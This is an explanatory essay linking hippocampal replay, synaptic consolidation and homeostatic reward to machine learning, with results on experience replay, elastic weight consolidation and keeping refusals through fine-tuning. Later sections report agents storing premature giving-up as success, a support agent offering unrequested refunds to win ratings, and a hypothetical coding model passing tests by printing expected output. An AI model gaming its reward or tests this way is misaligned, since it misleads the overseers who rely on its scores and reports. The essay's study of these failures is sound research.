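McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed a reason for playing memories back. They started from the fact that damage to the hippocampus impairs recent memories most. In two experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within 24 hours of learning something performed at chance when tested, while rats that lost the hippocampus later did much better. If the cortex only received a weaker copy of each memory at the start, older memories would never survive the damage better than newer ones. So something must strengthen the cortical copy while the hippocampus is still intact.

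A toy network shows why the cortex might need to learn slowly, from a mixture of old and new examples. Suppose the network predicts whether an animal flies by adding up the weights of its features. The weight for "bird" is 1, so a robin correctly scores 1. The weight for "penguin" is still 0, so a penguin wrongly scores 1 too. Training on penguins alone lowers both weights equally until they add up to 0, at 0.5 and −0.5. The penguin now scores 0, but the robin scores only 0.5. If training alternates between robins and penguins, the weights settle at 1 and −1 and both scores are correct, because the robin examples push the "bird" weight back up to 1 and leave the "penguin" weight to account for the exception.

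In the theory of *complementary learning systems*, the hippocampus stores a new episode quickly, without disturbing the knowledge already stored in the cortex. It then reinstates the episode in the cortex many times, mixed with other experience, and each repetition changes the cortical connections a little. In some severe cases of human amnesia, the lost memories reach back 15 years or more, which suggests that this consolidation can take that long. McClelland and colleagues argue that it needs to be slow because the cortex can find the structure shared by many experiences only if no single experience changes its connections much.

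Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built an image classifier along these lines. A fixed, pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, a fast memory stores some of these lists, and a simple classifier learns from them. The classifier was trained on 1,000 classes of image in 50 batches of 20 classes. After the last batch, it recognised 65.8% of images from the oldest five batches without replay and 83.5% with replay of everything in memory. Training on all the classes at once gave 84.4%. When the system replayed only the latest five batches, the figure fell to 41.2%, because replay protected the classes it included but made the classifier forget the others faster than with no replay. These are single runs, though the gaps are large.

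Unlike penalties on changes to important weights, replay doesn't require engineers to work out which weights are important.

### Experience replay in DeepMind's Atari system

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, describe a network that receives the screen of an Atari game and estimates the value of each joystick action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns like this:

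```
after every action:
    store (screen, action, reward, next screen)
    if the memory is full (a million entries), delete the oldest
after every fourth action:
    draw 32 entries at random, all equally likely
    for each entry:
        target = reward + 0.99 * highest value estimated for the next screen
        move the estimate for (screen, action) a little towards the target
```

The temporal-difference rule sets the target, using a stored moment instead of the present one. An older copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 updates, calculates the targets so that they don't shift with each update.

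The system draws eight old entries for each new one it stores, so it uses each entry about eight times on average. Replay also makes the training data more varied than a run of consecutive screens, which look almost identical. The current policy affects which screens come next, so if the network begins to favour moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen. Training on that alone could spoil its estimates for the right side.

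To measure the effect, the team trained the system with and without replay on five games, for 10 million frames each, and recorded the best average score:

| Game | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 10 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 142 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 2,868 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 1,003 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 373 |

Removing replay cut scores by between 61% and 97%. Both columns show results with the older copy of the network, which also mattered. In Seaquest, removing the copy but keeping replay gave a score of 823, lower than the score from removing replay but keeping the copy.

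### Order, speed and recombination

The Atari system draws separate moments from its memory in random order, whereas the hippocampus often replays whole paths. During ripples, a path that took a rat several seconds can replay in a fraction of a second, forwards or backwards. Replay is slower in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity during rapid eye movement sleep*, found that sequences covering tens of seconds to minutes of a rat's experience recurred at about their original speed. The hippocampus can also recombine experiences. Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026), in *Discovery by Dreaming*, point to replayed sequences that contain transitions the animal never made while awake.

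Replaying steps in a good order can make learning much more efficient. Suppose a corridor has four steps with food at the end, and a learner fully corrects an estimate at each update. If it replays the steps backwards, four updates carry the value of the food to the start of the corridor. If it draws steps at random, it needs 16 draws on average, because each step helps only after the step that follows it has been updated. For a corridor of ten steps, backward replay takes 10 updates and random replay takes 100 on average. A computer can easily make the extra draws, but an animal has a limited number of ripples in a night, so it would benefit more from choosing well which steps to replay.

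### How reward can select a memory

In *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, Mattar and Daw (2018) propose that the brain replays the memory that will help it earn the most reward. In their model, a memory's priority is its *gain* multiplied by its *need*. Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect in a situation if the replay improves its choice there. Need is how often the animal expects to be in that situation, with later visits counting for less.

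Suppose a rat has a 0.8 probability of passing junction A on its next trip and a 0.2 probability of passing junction B. Except for one right turn at each junction, it has always turned left, which gives it one pellet and one drop of water. Turning right gave it two pellets and three drops at A, and six pellets and one drop at B. For simplicity, assume that only the next trip counts and that replaying a right turn once sets the rat's estimate of that turn's reward to what it found there. The rat values only pellets when hungry and only water when thirsty.

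| Memory | Need | Gain if hungry | Priority if hungry | Gain if thirsty | Priority if thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning right at A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Turning right at B | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The hungry rat replays B first, even though it rarely goes there, while the thirsty rat replays A first. Both rats have the same memories, but their different reward functions change which one they replay first.

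Gain, unlike prediction error, depends on whether the animal's choice changes. If the rat unexpectedly found two pellets on the left at A, there would be a prediction error, but the rat would keep turning left, so replaying the memory would gain nothing. Engineers have mostly used prediction error, the simpler measure. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *prioritised experience replay*, which favours memories with large prediction errors, and it beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

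Mattar and Daw's simulated animals tend to replay paths backwards after a reward, when gain is high near the food, and forwards before setting off, when need is high for the places just ahead. Recordings from rats support part of this. When Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster (2016) changed the amount of reward at one end of a track, backward replay increased with a larger reward, but forward replay didn't.

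Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) let rats choose between food and water in a T-shaped maze, on days when they were short of one or the other. The rats preferred what they lacked, but their replay favoured the path to the other reward. Gain explains why the preferred path came up less often, since the rats were already choosing it, but it doesn't easily explain why they replayed a path they were unlikely to take. So motivation seems to affect replay, but not always by bringing up what the animal currently wants.

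### Sleep phases for language models

A deployed language model normally loses whatever was in its context when the session ends. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest adding an external memory as the fast store and occasionally training the model's weights on selected memories, as the hippocampus is thought to train the cortex.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two sleep stages. Its model has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. In one stage, before a fast block overwrites what it has learned, the system adds a few new weights to a slower block. It trains only these weights, using *distillation*, so that the changed model gives much the same answers as the old one. In the other stage, called "dreaming", the model writes training texts for itself, and the system keeps the most promising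 ones plus a few random ones. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each text and rewards the model if that copy does better on a task.

One test used 200 passages and 974 questions about them, which the model had to answer without seeing the passages again. The original model got 31.9% right, and ordinary training on the passages raised this only to 32.0%. The full sleep system reached 46.2%, or 36.2% without dreaming. An earlier method called SEAL, which also trains a model on texts it writes itself, reached 43.2%, so the sleep system improved on it by only three points. In another test, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained, while one with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The comparison with sleep is loose, since the system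 tests each dream on a copy of the model and nobody has shown that a sleeping brain does the same.

Zahn and colleagues claim that recombining memories is more valuable than rehearsing them. They trained language models through adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Extra practice on material from the same domain had no measurable effect, as the largest drop, 1.8 percentage points, was smaller than its uncertainty of 4.4. Texts that connected different fields raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 5.64 points, and all five runs improved. Pairing the fields at random raised it by only 1.74 points, so the particular connections seem to matter.

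The evidence for the contrast is weaker than it looks. Single-domain practice used adapters of rank 128, while the 5.64-point gain needed rank 256. At rank 128, the cross-domain texts produced a gain of only 1.17 points, which is also indistinguishable from zero. A single-domain comparison at rank 256 gave a result of exactly zero, but it trained both versions on the same data, so that result is weak evidence. The effect didn't appear in two models with about 70 billion parameters, and a Mistral model did worse in all nine comparisons, by 4.29 points on average.

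Zahn and colleagues also tested a symbolic system called Sapience, which looks for connections between stored scientific claims. Judges accepted its connections as genuine for all five real pairs of fields and at most one of five scrambled pairs. Zahn works at Sapience Labs, and five pairs is a small sample, so the result needs independent replication. The broader conclusion that consolidation is "not for remembering" conflicts with the results from Mouchon's classifier, which benefited greatly from rehearsing old examples.

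### Replay as written lessons

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights fixed. The agent attempts a task eight times, and a language-model judge flags the attempts that failed and those that succeeded through faulty reasoning. The system then compares all eight, writes a lesson, notes when it applies, and checks it against the lessons already in memory, adding or deleting entries as needed. On later tasks, the agent reads the lessons that seem relevant.

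For example, the agent succeeded in only one of eight attempts to create a software project on a website and add two people to it. The resulting lesson was that a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators" only opened a help page. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts without memory and succeeded in all eight with it.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Hippo raised success from 64.2% to 72.9% on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and from 81.5% to 88.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. It increased the cost of a WebArena task by about 12%. Song and colleagues also report the gain from retrying. Across four WebArena sites, the agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts, and it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8% per attempt on those sites. Retrying can therefore match the memory system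 if something can reliably identify the successful attempt, which is often difficult.

Storing more lessons didn't always help. In a sequence of 450 software tasks, two rival memory systems improved at first and then fell below an agent with no memory. After 400 tasks, one of them had stored 665 entries, compared with Hippo's 83. Rewriting old lessons too freely also hurt performance. A version of Hippo that repeatedly edited its entries scored 54.6% on WebArena, almost ten points below an agent with no memory.

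### From practice to aims

In the Atari system, each memory includes the reward that came with it, so replay doesn't change the reward function, but it can still change what the program does. Suppose the maze program replayed only the trips on which it found food. Its estimates for both arms would climb towards 1, because every replayed trip ended in food, and it would no longer favour the left arm. Prioritised replay carries a similar risk, which Schaul and colleagues reduce by making smaller updates from memories that the system replays too often.

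A language-model agent's written memories can contain a mistaken view of what counts as success. When Song and colleagues replaced Hippo's judge with plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. Some tasks accepted "N/A" as the correct answer, so an agent that gave up too early could still pass. The memory then stored giving up as a successful method, and the agent did it again on later tasks.

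Using a memory can also strengthen it. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, an agent that reinforces and updates the experience it recalls, while unused experience becomes more abstract. On a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the same model without added memory. The same process could entrench a bad habit, since each use of a bad lesson keeps it available for the next task. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested this, because both measured task success rather than changes in what their agents pursue.

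Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and a coding agent in their tests refused fewer harmful requests. In one scenario, a customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with high ratings offered refunds that customers hadn't asked for.

The refund case looks more like reward hacking than a new aim. The agent was plausibly still trying to satisfy customers, and its memory gave it an easy way to score well. While the weights stay fixed, a developer should be able to restore the earlier behaviour by deleting the records. Deletion is not enough once a sleep phase has trained the model on them, so the developer would need to check the records before consolidation. With dreaming, the developer would also need to check the task score, because a faulty score would reward the model for writing texts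 that teach it to exploit the fault.

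## Protecting stored memories and protecting trained values

Replay protects old learning by repeating it. A brain can also protect what it has learned by making some synapses harder to change, and engineers have copied this idea in artificial networks. Some researchers now use the resulting methods to try to preserve a language model's safety training during further training on another task.

### Fast and slow synapses

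A synapse that changes easily stores new memories well but soon loses old ones. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, calculated how soon. Suppose each synapse is a switch with two settings, weak and strong, and a memory is a pattern of settings across many synapses. If later experience resets each synapse about every five seconds, a memory stored in a million synapses lasts about 30 seconds, and one stored in a billion lasts about a minute.

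Memories can last longer if switches are less likely to flip, but they start out weaker. By the same formulas, a memory in a million synapses lasts longest, about half an hour, if each event has a 0.3% chance of flipping a switch. But so few switches flip when the memory is first stored that its signal starts out less than three times as strong as the background noise. With switches that always flip, the signal starts out about 1,000 times as strong as the noise.

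Fusi and colleagues proposed that each synapse has a series of states, some easy to change and others hard. New memories register strongly in the synapses that are easy to change, while those that are hard to change keep older memories. In this model, a memory's initial strength and lifetime both grow almost in proportion to the square root of the number of synapses.

In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) improved on this with a model they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads down the row. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube is narrower than the last, so the far end of the row responds very slowly. Liquid also flows back, so the slow beakers pull the first one towards its older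 level. The trace of a memory then fades with the square root of time, so it halves each time the memory's age quadruples. The lifetime of a memory grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

Both models assume random, unrelated memories and an observer who can read every synapse, so they give upper limits on what a brain could do. Experiments in mice provide more direct evidence that synapses protect skills. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its dendritic spines, the small bumps on neurons where synapses form, grow larger and stay large for months while the mouse learns other things. When researchers selectively erased these spines, the mice lost the skill.

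### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, cite these mouse experiments as the inspiration for *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). EWC lets a network learn a new task while limiting changes to the weights that mattered for the old one.

The method follows from Bayes' rule. Training a network amounts to searching for its most probable weights, θ, given the data. If the data come in two independent batches, A for the old task and B for the new one, then

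```
log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) - constant
```

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second contains everything the old task implies about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so reversing the signs gives a loss to minimise:

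```
loss = new-task loss + Σ (λ/2) * F * (θ - θ_old)²
```

The sum runs over all the weights. F, the *Fisher information*, measures how sensitive the network's output on the old task is to each weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

If λ is 1, moving an important weight with F = 10 by 1 adds ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 to the loss, while moving an unimportant weight with F = 0.1 by the same amount adds only 0.05. If the new-task loss for each weight is ½(1 − move)², both weights would move by 1 without the penalty. With the penalty, each weight moves by 1 / (1 + F), which is 0.09 for the important weight and 0.91 for the unimportant one.

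EWC also solves the robin and penguin problem from the previous section without showing the network any more robins. A robin lacks the "penguin" feature, so the "penguin" weight doesn't affect the robin's score and has an F of 0, while the "bird" weight has a high F. When the network then trains on penguins, the "bird" weight ends at 1 and the "penguin" weight at −1, and both animals get the right score.

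In their first test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then made new tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but left it too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones.

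The second test trained an agent on ten Atari games in sequence, with a score of 1 for each game played at human level. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games but didn't match ten separately trained networks, even with aids such as replay memories and a few reserved weights for each game. To check whether F measures a weight's importance, the team added noise to the weights of a trained agent. Noise that spared the weights with a high F did less harm than uniform noise, so F does measure importance. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to F, also lowered the score, so EWC fails to protect some weights that the old task needs.

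Later tests of EWC have had mixed results. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and again found much less forgetting but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks. Robotics researchers still use EWC. *Act on What You See* (2026) describes a robot that first learns to move considerately around people, then learns to slow down or stop before a collision, with EWC protecting the first skill while it learns the second. On language models, EWC has done worse than methods that store old examples.

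### A memory that steers later learning

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (Kim and Choi, 2026) presents DeltaHippo, a system that protects old learning differently. A change to a network's weights alters an old answer only if it affects the kind of input that produced that answer. In the robin network, a change to the "penguin" weight can't affect its answers about robins. DeltaHippo generalises this to combinations of features, which it treats as directions in the space of possible inputs.

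At the end of each task, in a phase the researchers call "sleep", the network processes the task's training data again without changing its weights. For each group of weights, a separate memory records which input directions the task used and how strongly. While the network learns the next task, the memory shrinks any update along a recorded direction by the factor f / (f + μs), where s is the strength of the direction, f is a noise level and μ grows with the amount of earlier experience. With f = 1 and μ = 1, an update shrinks to 25% of its size along a direction of strength 3 and to 1% along a direction of strength 99. The researchers remove the memory after training.

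In one test, language models learned 40 kinds of relation between people, organisations and places, in eight batches. With ordinary training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.5% of the first batch's questions correctly after learning that batch, but none correctly after learning the second. Its final accuracy over all eight batches was 37.6%, compared with 66.9% when most of the network was frozen after the first batch and 77.4% with DeltaHippo. DeltaHippo's advantage over freezing averaged 17.5 points across six models on this test, but it was much smaller on two other tests and disappeared on a fourth.

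Kim and Choi also altered the memory partway through training. When they rotated the recorded directions but kept their strengths, the model lost the earlier batches. The model also lost those batches when they matched the size of each update to DeltaHippo's but left its direction unchanged, so the benefit doesn't come from learning more slowly. Reconnecting the memory after the damage didn't restore the old answers, because the memory contains no copy of them.

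The comparison with the hippocampus is loose. DeltaHippo's memory never replays old episodes, and Kim and Choi describe the hippocampal accounts as design principles rather than a biological model. Their tests cover only classification, so they don't show whether the method would preserve a model's behaviour in open conversation.

### Keeping safety training through fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Customers often then train the models further on their own data, which is called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, with refusal as the old task and the customer's task as the new one.

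They trained LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 10,000 examples of safe behaviour. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that only looked harmful, which were there to prevent needless refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on mathematics, film reviews or programming and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several protective methods:

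- EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered for the safety training.
- Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's internal activity on the customer's data close to what it was before fine-tuning.
- Dark Experience Replay stores a few safety examples with the original model's output scores, and trains the changed model to reproduce those scores.

| Method | Complied with harmful requests after mathematics | Mathematics score | Complied with harmful requests after programming | Programming score |
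|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC protected refusals poorly during mathematics training. It protected them better during programming training, but the model learned less than half as much of the new skill. One plausible reason is that EWC holds individual weights in place, while safety depends on what the whole network does. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that limiting weight changes isn't enough and proposes also limiting changes to the network's internal activity. Another possible reason is that EWC's penalty rises smoothly as the weights move. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites work suggesting that safety collapses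 suddenly once the weights leave a certain region, in which case a smooth penalty would give no special protection at its edge.

Replay did much better with only 250 stored safety examples for mathematics and 500 for programming. When the researchers made 10% of the mathematics data harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests to 76.7%, while replay kept it to 2.3%. With 30% harmful data, replay still kept compliance to 4.8%. Learning without Forgetting kept compliance low at 10% harmful data but failed at 20%, where compliance reached 55.6%. In two other small models, compliance was 7.1% and 4.0% with replay, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

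This protection also made the model refuse more harmless requests. After fine-tuning on the mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, the model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The tables contain no error bars, and all the models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact numbers may not carry over to today's large systems. The tests measure refusals, which are only a small part of what a developer might mean by a model's values. A model could keep refusing the same requests while becoming more likely to flatter its users or exploit faulty tests.

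Methods based on stored examples can preserve refusals through later training, at least in small models. In the safety tests, replay worked better than the method copied from synapses.

### Extinguished fear can return

The model complied with most harmful requests after training on the mathematics data, which contained no harmful answers. It can't have learned the content of its harmful answers from mathematics problems, so the safety training must have left that knowledge in place. Anthony Zador makes a related point when he calls safety training a veneer. Animal experiments on fear show a similar pattern.

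A rat that has learned to freeze at a tone followed by a shock will gradually stop freezing if the tone sounds many times without a shock. Psychologists call this *extinction*. According to *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, most researchers think that the rat forms a second memory, that the tone is now safe, which suppresses the first without erasing it. The main evidence is that the fear can return without any new pairing of tone and shock:

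- In *spontaneous recovery*, it returns after time has passed.
- In *renewal*, it returns when the rat hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened.
- In *reinstatement*, it returns after an unexpected shock without the tone.

Recordings and stimulation of neurons support this account. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* describes separate groups of hippocampal cells for learning a fear and for extinguishing it. The fear cells are less active during extinction and more active again during spontaneous recovery. In *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, artificially reactivating the fear cells in rats was enough to bring the fear back, while reactivating the extinction cells reduced a relapse that the researchers had induced through another brain region. The question isn't fully settled,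 since *Memory engram stability and flexibility* also cites studies in which extinction reversed some of the synaptic changes made by fear learning.

Safety training resembles extinction in that a new response seems to suppress an old one without erasing it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* cites a theory that language models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour when developers train them further. But the causes of relapse differ between extinction and safety training. A model with fixed weights can't show spontaneous recovery, because it doesn't change with time. Renewal is a closer match, because a model that learned to refuse in one kind of conversation may fail to refuse in a very different one. Relapse after fine-tuning on mathematics resembles neither, because the fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the refusal.

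Kim and Choi found a similar difference between losing knowledge and losing access to it. When they switched off DeltaHippo's memory, the model's score on earlier batches fell by about 80 points. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still distinguish the old categories almost as well as before. The later training had hidden useful knowledge. If safety training hides harmful knowledge in the same way, a low compliance rate doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

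### Rewriting a recalled memory

Recalling a settled memory can make it fragile again. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, trained rats to fear a tone and waited either 1 or 14 days, long enough for the memory to consolidate. They then played the tone again and infused a drug that blocks protein synthesis into the amygdala. When tested later, the rats no longer showed the fear. The memory stayed intact if the rats received the drug without hearing the tone again, or six hours after hearing it. A recalled memory therefore seems to need new proteins to settle again, a process called *reconsolidation*, and can be changed for a few hours after recall.

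Fear lost in this way seems less likely to return than extinguished fear. *A Naturally-Occurring Histone Acetyltransferase Inhibitor Derived from Garcinia indica* cites earlier studies in which the fear didn't return with time, in a new place or after a reminder shock. Therapists would like to get the same effect without drugs, by prompting a brief recall and then starting extinction while the memory can still be changed. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How Fear Memory is Updated*, describe the results as promising but mixed, partly because it's hard to predict whether a reminder will trigger reconsolidation or extinction.

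The closest thing to reconsolidation in AI occurs in agents with written memories. Hippocam, an agent built by Zeng and colleagues, updates entries when it recalls them. Neural network weights have no known equivalent of the few hours in which a recalled memory is open to change. Answering a question doesn't change a deployed model's weights, and during training an optimiser can change a weight whether or not the network has just used it. The safety methods above come from research on catastrophic forgetting, and their tests don't involve extinction or reconsolidation.

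An engineer could build such a window, for example by prompting a network to produce an unwanted response and then allowing changes only to the weights involved. This might remove one behaviour and leave others alone, in the same way that the drug affected only the memory the rats had just recalled. But many behaviours in a network share the same weights, so the changes could easily affect others. Rat experiments also suggest that the procedure could remove a refusal instead of the behaviour it was holding back. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, researchers gave rats a similar drug after a reminder. Rats that hadn't gone through extinction lost their fear, but in rats that had, the fear came back, because the drug disrupted the memory that the situation was safe.

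### Protecting a bad lesson

All these methods protect whatever the network learned first. EWC calculates F from how the network behaves, so it strongly penalises changes to weights that matter to that behaviour, whether or not the developer wanted it. Dark Experience Replay reproduces the original model's outputs, including any mistakes. DeltaHippo's memory records which inputs a task used, but not whether what the network learned was good.

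Suppose a coding model has learned during reward training to pass tests by printing the expected output, and this habit depends on a weight with F = 10. If the developer applies EWC before noticing the problem, later training that would have moved the weight by 1 moves it by only 0.09. The developer can reduce λ or remove the EWC penalty, but must first discover that the model has learned the wrong thing.

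## Hunger, satiety and rewards that run out

A rat that has just eaten its fill will walk past the maze arm it was hurrying towards an hour earlier. It still remembers where the food is, but no longer wants it enough to go there. The maze program never becomes sated, because its code gives the same reward for the thousandth pellet as for the first. Some researchers think AI systems would be safer if their rewards ran out as an animal's do.

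### Reward as a fall in drive

*Homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) bases a reward function on homeostasis. Each variable has a *set point*, its ideal level. The *drive* is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and an outcome's reward is how much it lowers the drive.

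Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10, the drive is the squared distance from it, and a meal adds 3 units of energy:

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal gives a starving animal a reward of 27 and a slightly hungry one a reward of 9. A full animal would do better not to eat it.

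The squared distance also makes the animal cautious. At an energy level of 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 units is worth 27. A coin flip between 6 units and nothing provides the same food on average but is worth only 18, because the second 3 units add much less than the first 3.

In the general version, the drive is the m-th root of the sum of the variables' deviations, each raised to the power n. If m is greater than 1 and n is greater than m, a strong need also makes other rewards less attractive. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that removes an energy deficit of 3 is worth 9 to an animal that isn't thirsty. If the animal also has a water deficit of 4, the same meal is worth only about 2.4. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

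### Why the animal has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with this reward function keeps its body as stable as possible by collecting as much reward as possible, provided it discounts future rewards. For an agent that ends at its set point, the two quantities are related like this:

```
discounted reward = drive at the start - (1 - γ) * discounted sum of later drives
```

The agent can't change its starting drive, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives low. If γ is 1, the second term disappears and every route to the set point gives the same total reward.

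An animal at level 7 can eat one meal now and stay at 10, which earns 9. Or it can first starve itself down to 4 and then eat two meals, which earns −27, 27 and 9 in turn. Without discounting, the second plan also earns 9 in total, so the animal has no reason to avoid making itself hungry for the pleasure of eating. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second plan earns only about 4.6.

Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount at all. Their result holds for any γ below 1, so it doesn't explain the particular discount factors that Masset and colleagues measured in mice.

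### Anticipation and taste

Animals often act before their temperature falls, unlike a thermostat, which turns on the heating only afterwards. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which cools the body, always after the same cue. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

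The homeostatic model learns the same response. Warming up before the injection moves the body slightly away from its set point but prevents a larger deviation later. An agent can therefore have a reason to act even when all its variables are at their set points.

Digestion is slow, yet dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain estimates a meal's effect from its taste. In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Saccharin tastes rewarding but contains no calories, so like the faulty sensor in the maze cup, it produces reward without what the reward was supposed to track.

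To model overeating, the two researchers add a bonus for very tasty food, which the animal gets whether or not it is hungry. In the worked example, a bonus of 12 raises the reward for a meal at level 10 from −9 to 3, so the animal eats and reaches 13. At 13, another meal would earn −27 + 12 = −15, so it stops. The animal still stops eating, but at a higher level than it would without the bonus, and the agents in the researchers' simulations likewise settled above their set point. If the bonus grew with every meal, the animal might never stop.

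### The salt experiment

In an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), a metal lever appeared just before rats received an unpleasant solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives and showed them the lever again. The rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not yet tasted the salt while depleted, so all their experience of it had been bad.

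A learner that stores only values can't do this. The temporal-difference rule would have given the lever a negative value, say −9, which would not change until a new outcome produced an error. Multiplying it by the strength of the need would only make it more negative. Adding the body's state to the description of each situation doesn't help much either, because the rats had never encountered the lever while short of sodium.

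The behaviour makes sense if the rat stores what the lever predicts and works out the value when it sees the lever. Suppose the lever predicts 3 units of salt and the set point is 10. A rat whose salt level is already 10 expects a reward of −9, while a rat at 4 expects 27 without having learned anything more about the lever. The psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that learned cues interact with the body's current state in roughly this way, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to cover how the brain might make this adjustment.

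Other experiments found similar effects. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats short of sodium sought out a sour or bitter liquid that had previously been mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, under normal conditions salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had previously seen for sugar.

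Salt may be a special case, however. The same dopamine paper describes it as the only food known to its authors that can either punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body. Research on *incentive learning* seems to conflict with the salt result. A rat that learns to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while full may not press harder when hungry until it has eaten that food while hungry. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, treats this apparent conflict as something a theory of motivation has to explain. One plausible explanation is that rats have an innate link between a lack of sodium and the taste of salt, but have to learn which new foods relieve hunger.

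To get this flexibility, an engineer would keep the agent's knowledge of what leads to what separate from the rule that judges outcomes. The agent could then respond to a new need without retraining. But the engineer would have to build in the rule for that need beforehand, because the rats' experience could not have taught them that salt would be good.

### The hundredth paperclip

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If each paperclip earns 1 point, the millionth is worth as much as the first, and the AI never has a reason to stop.

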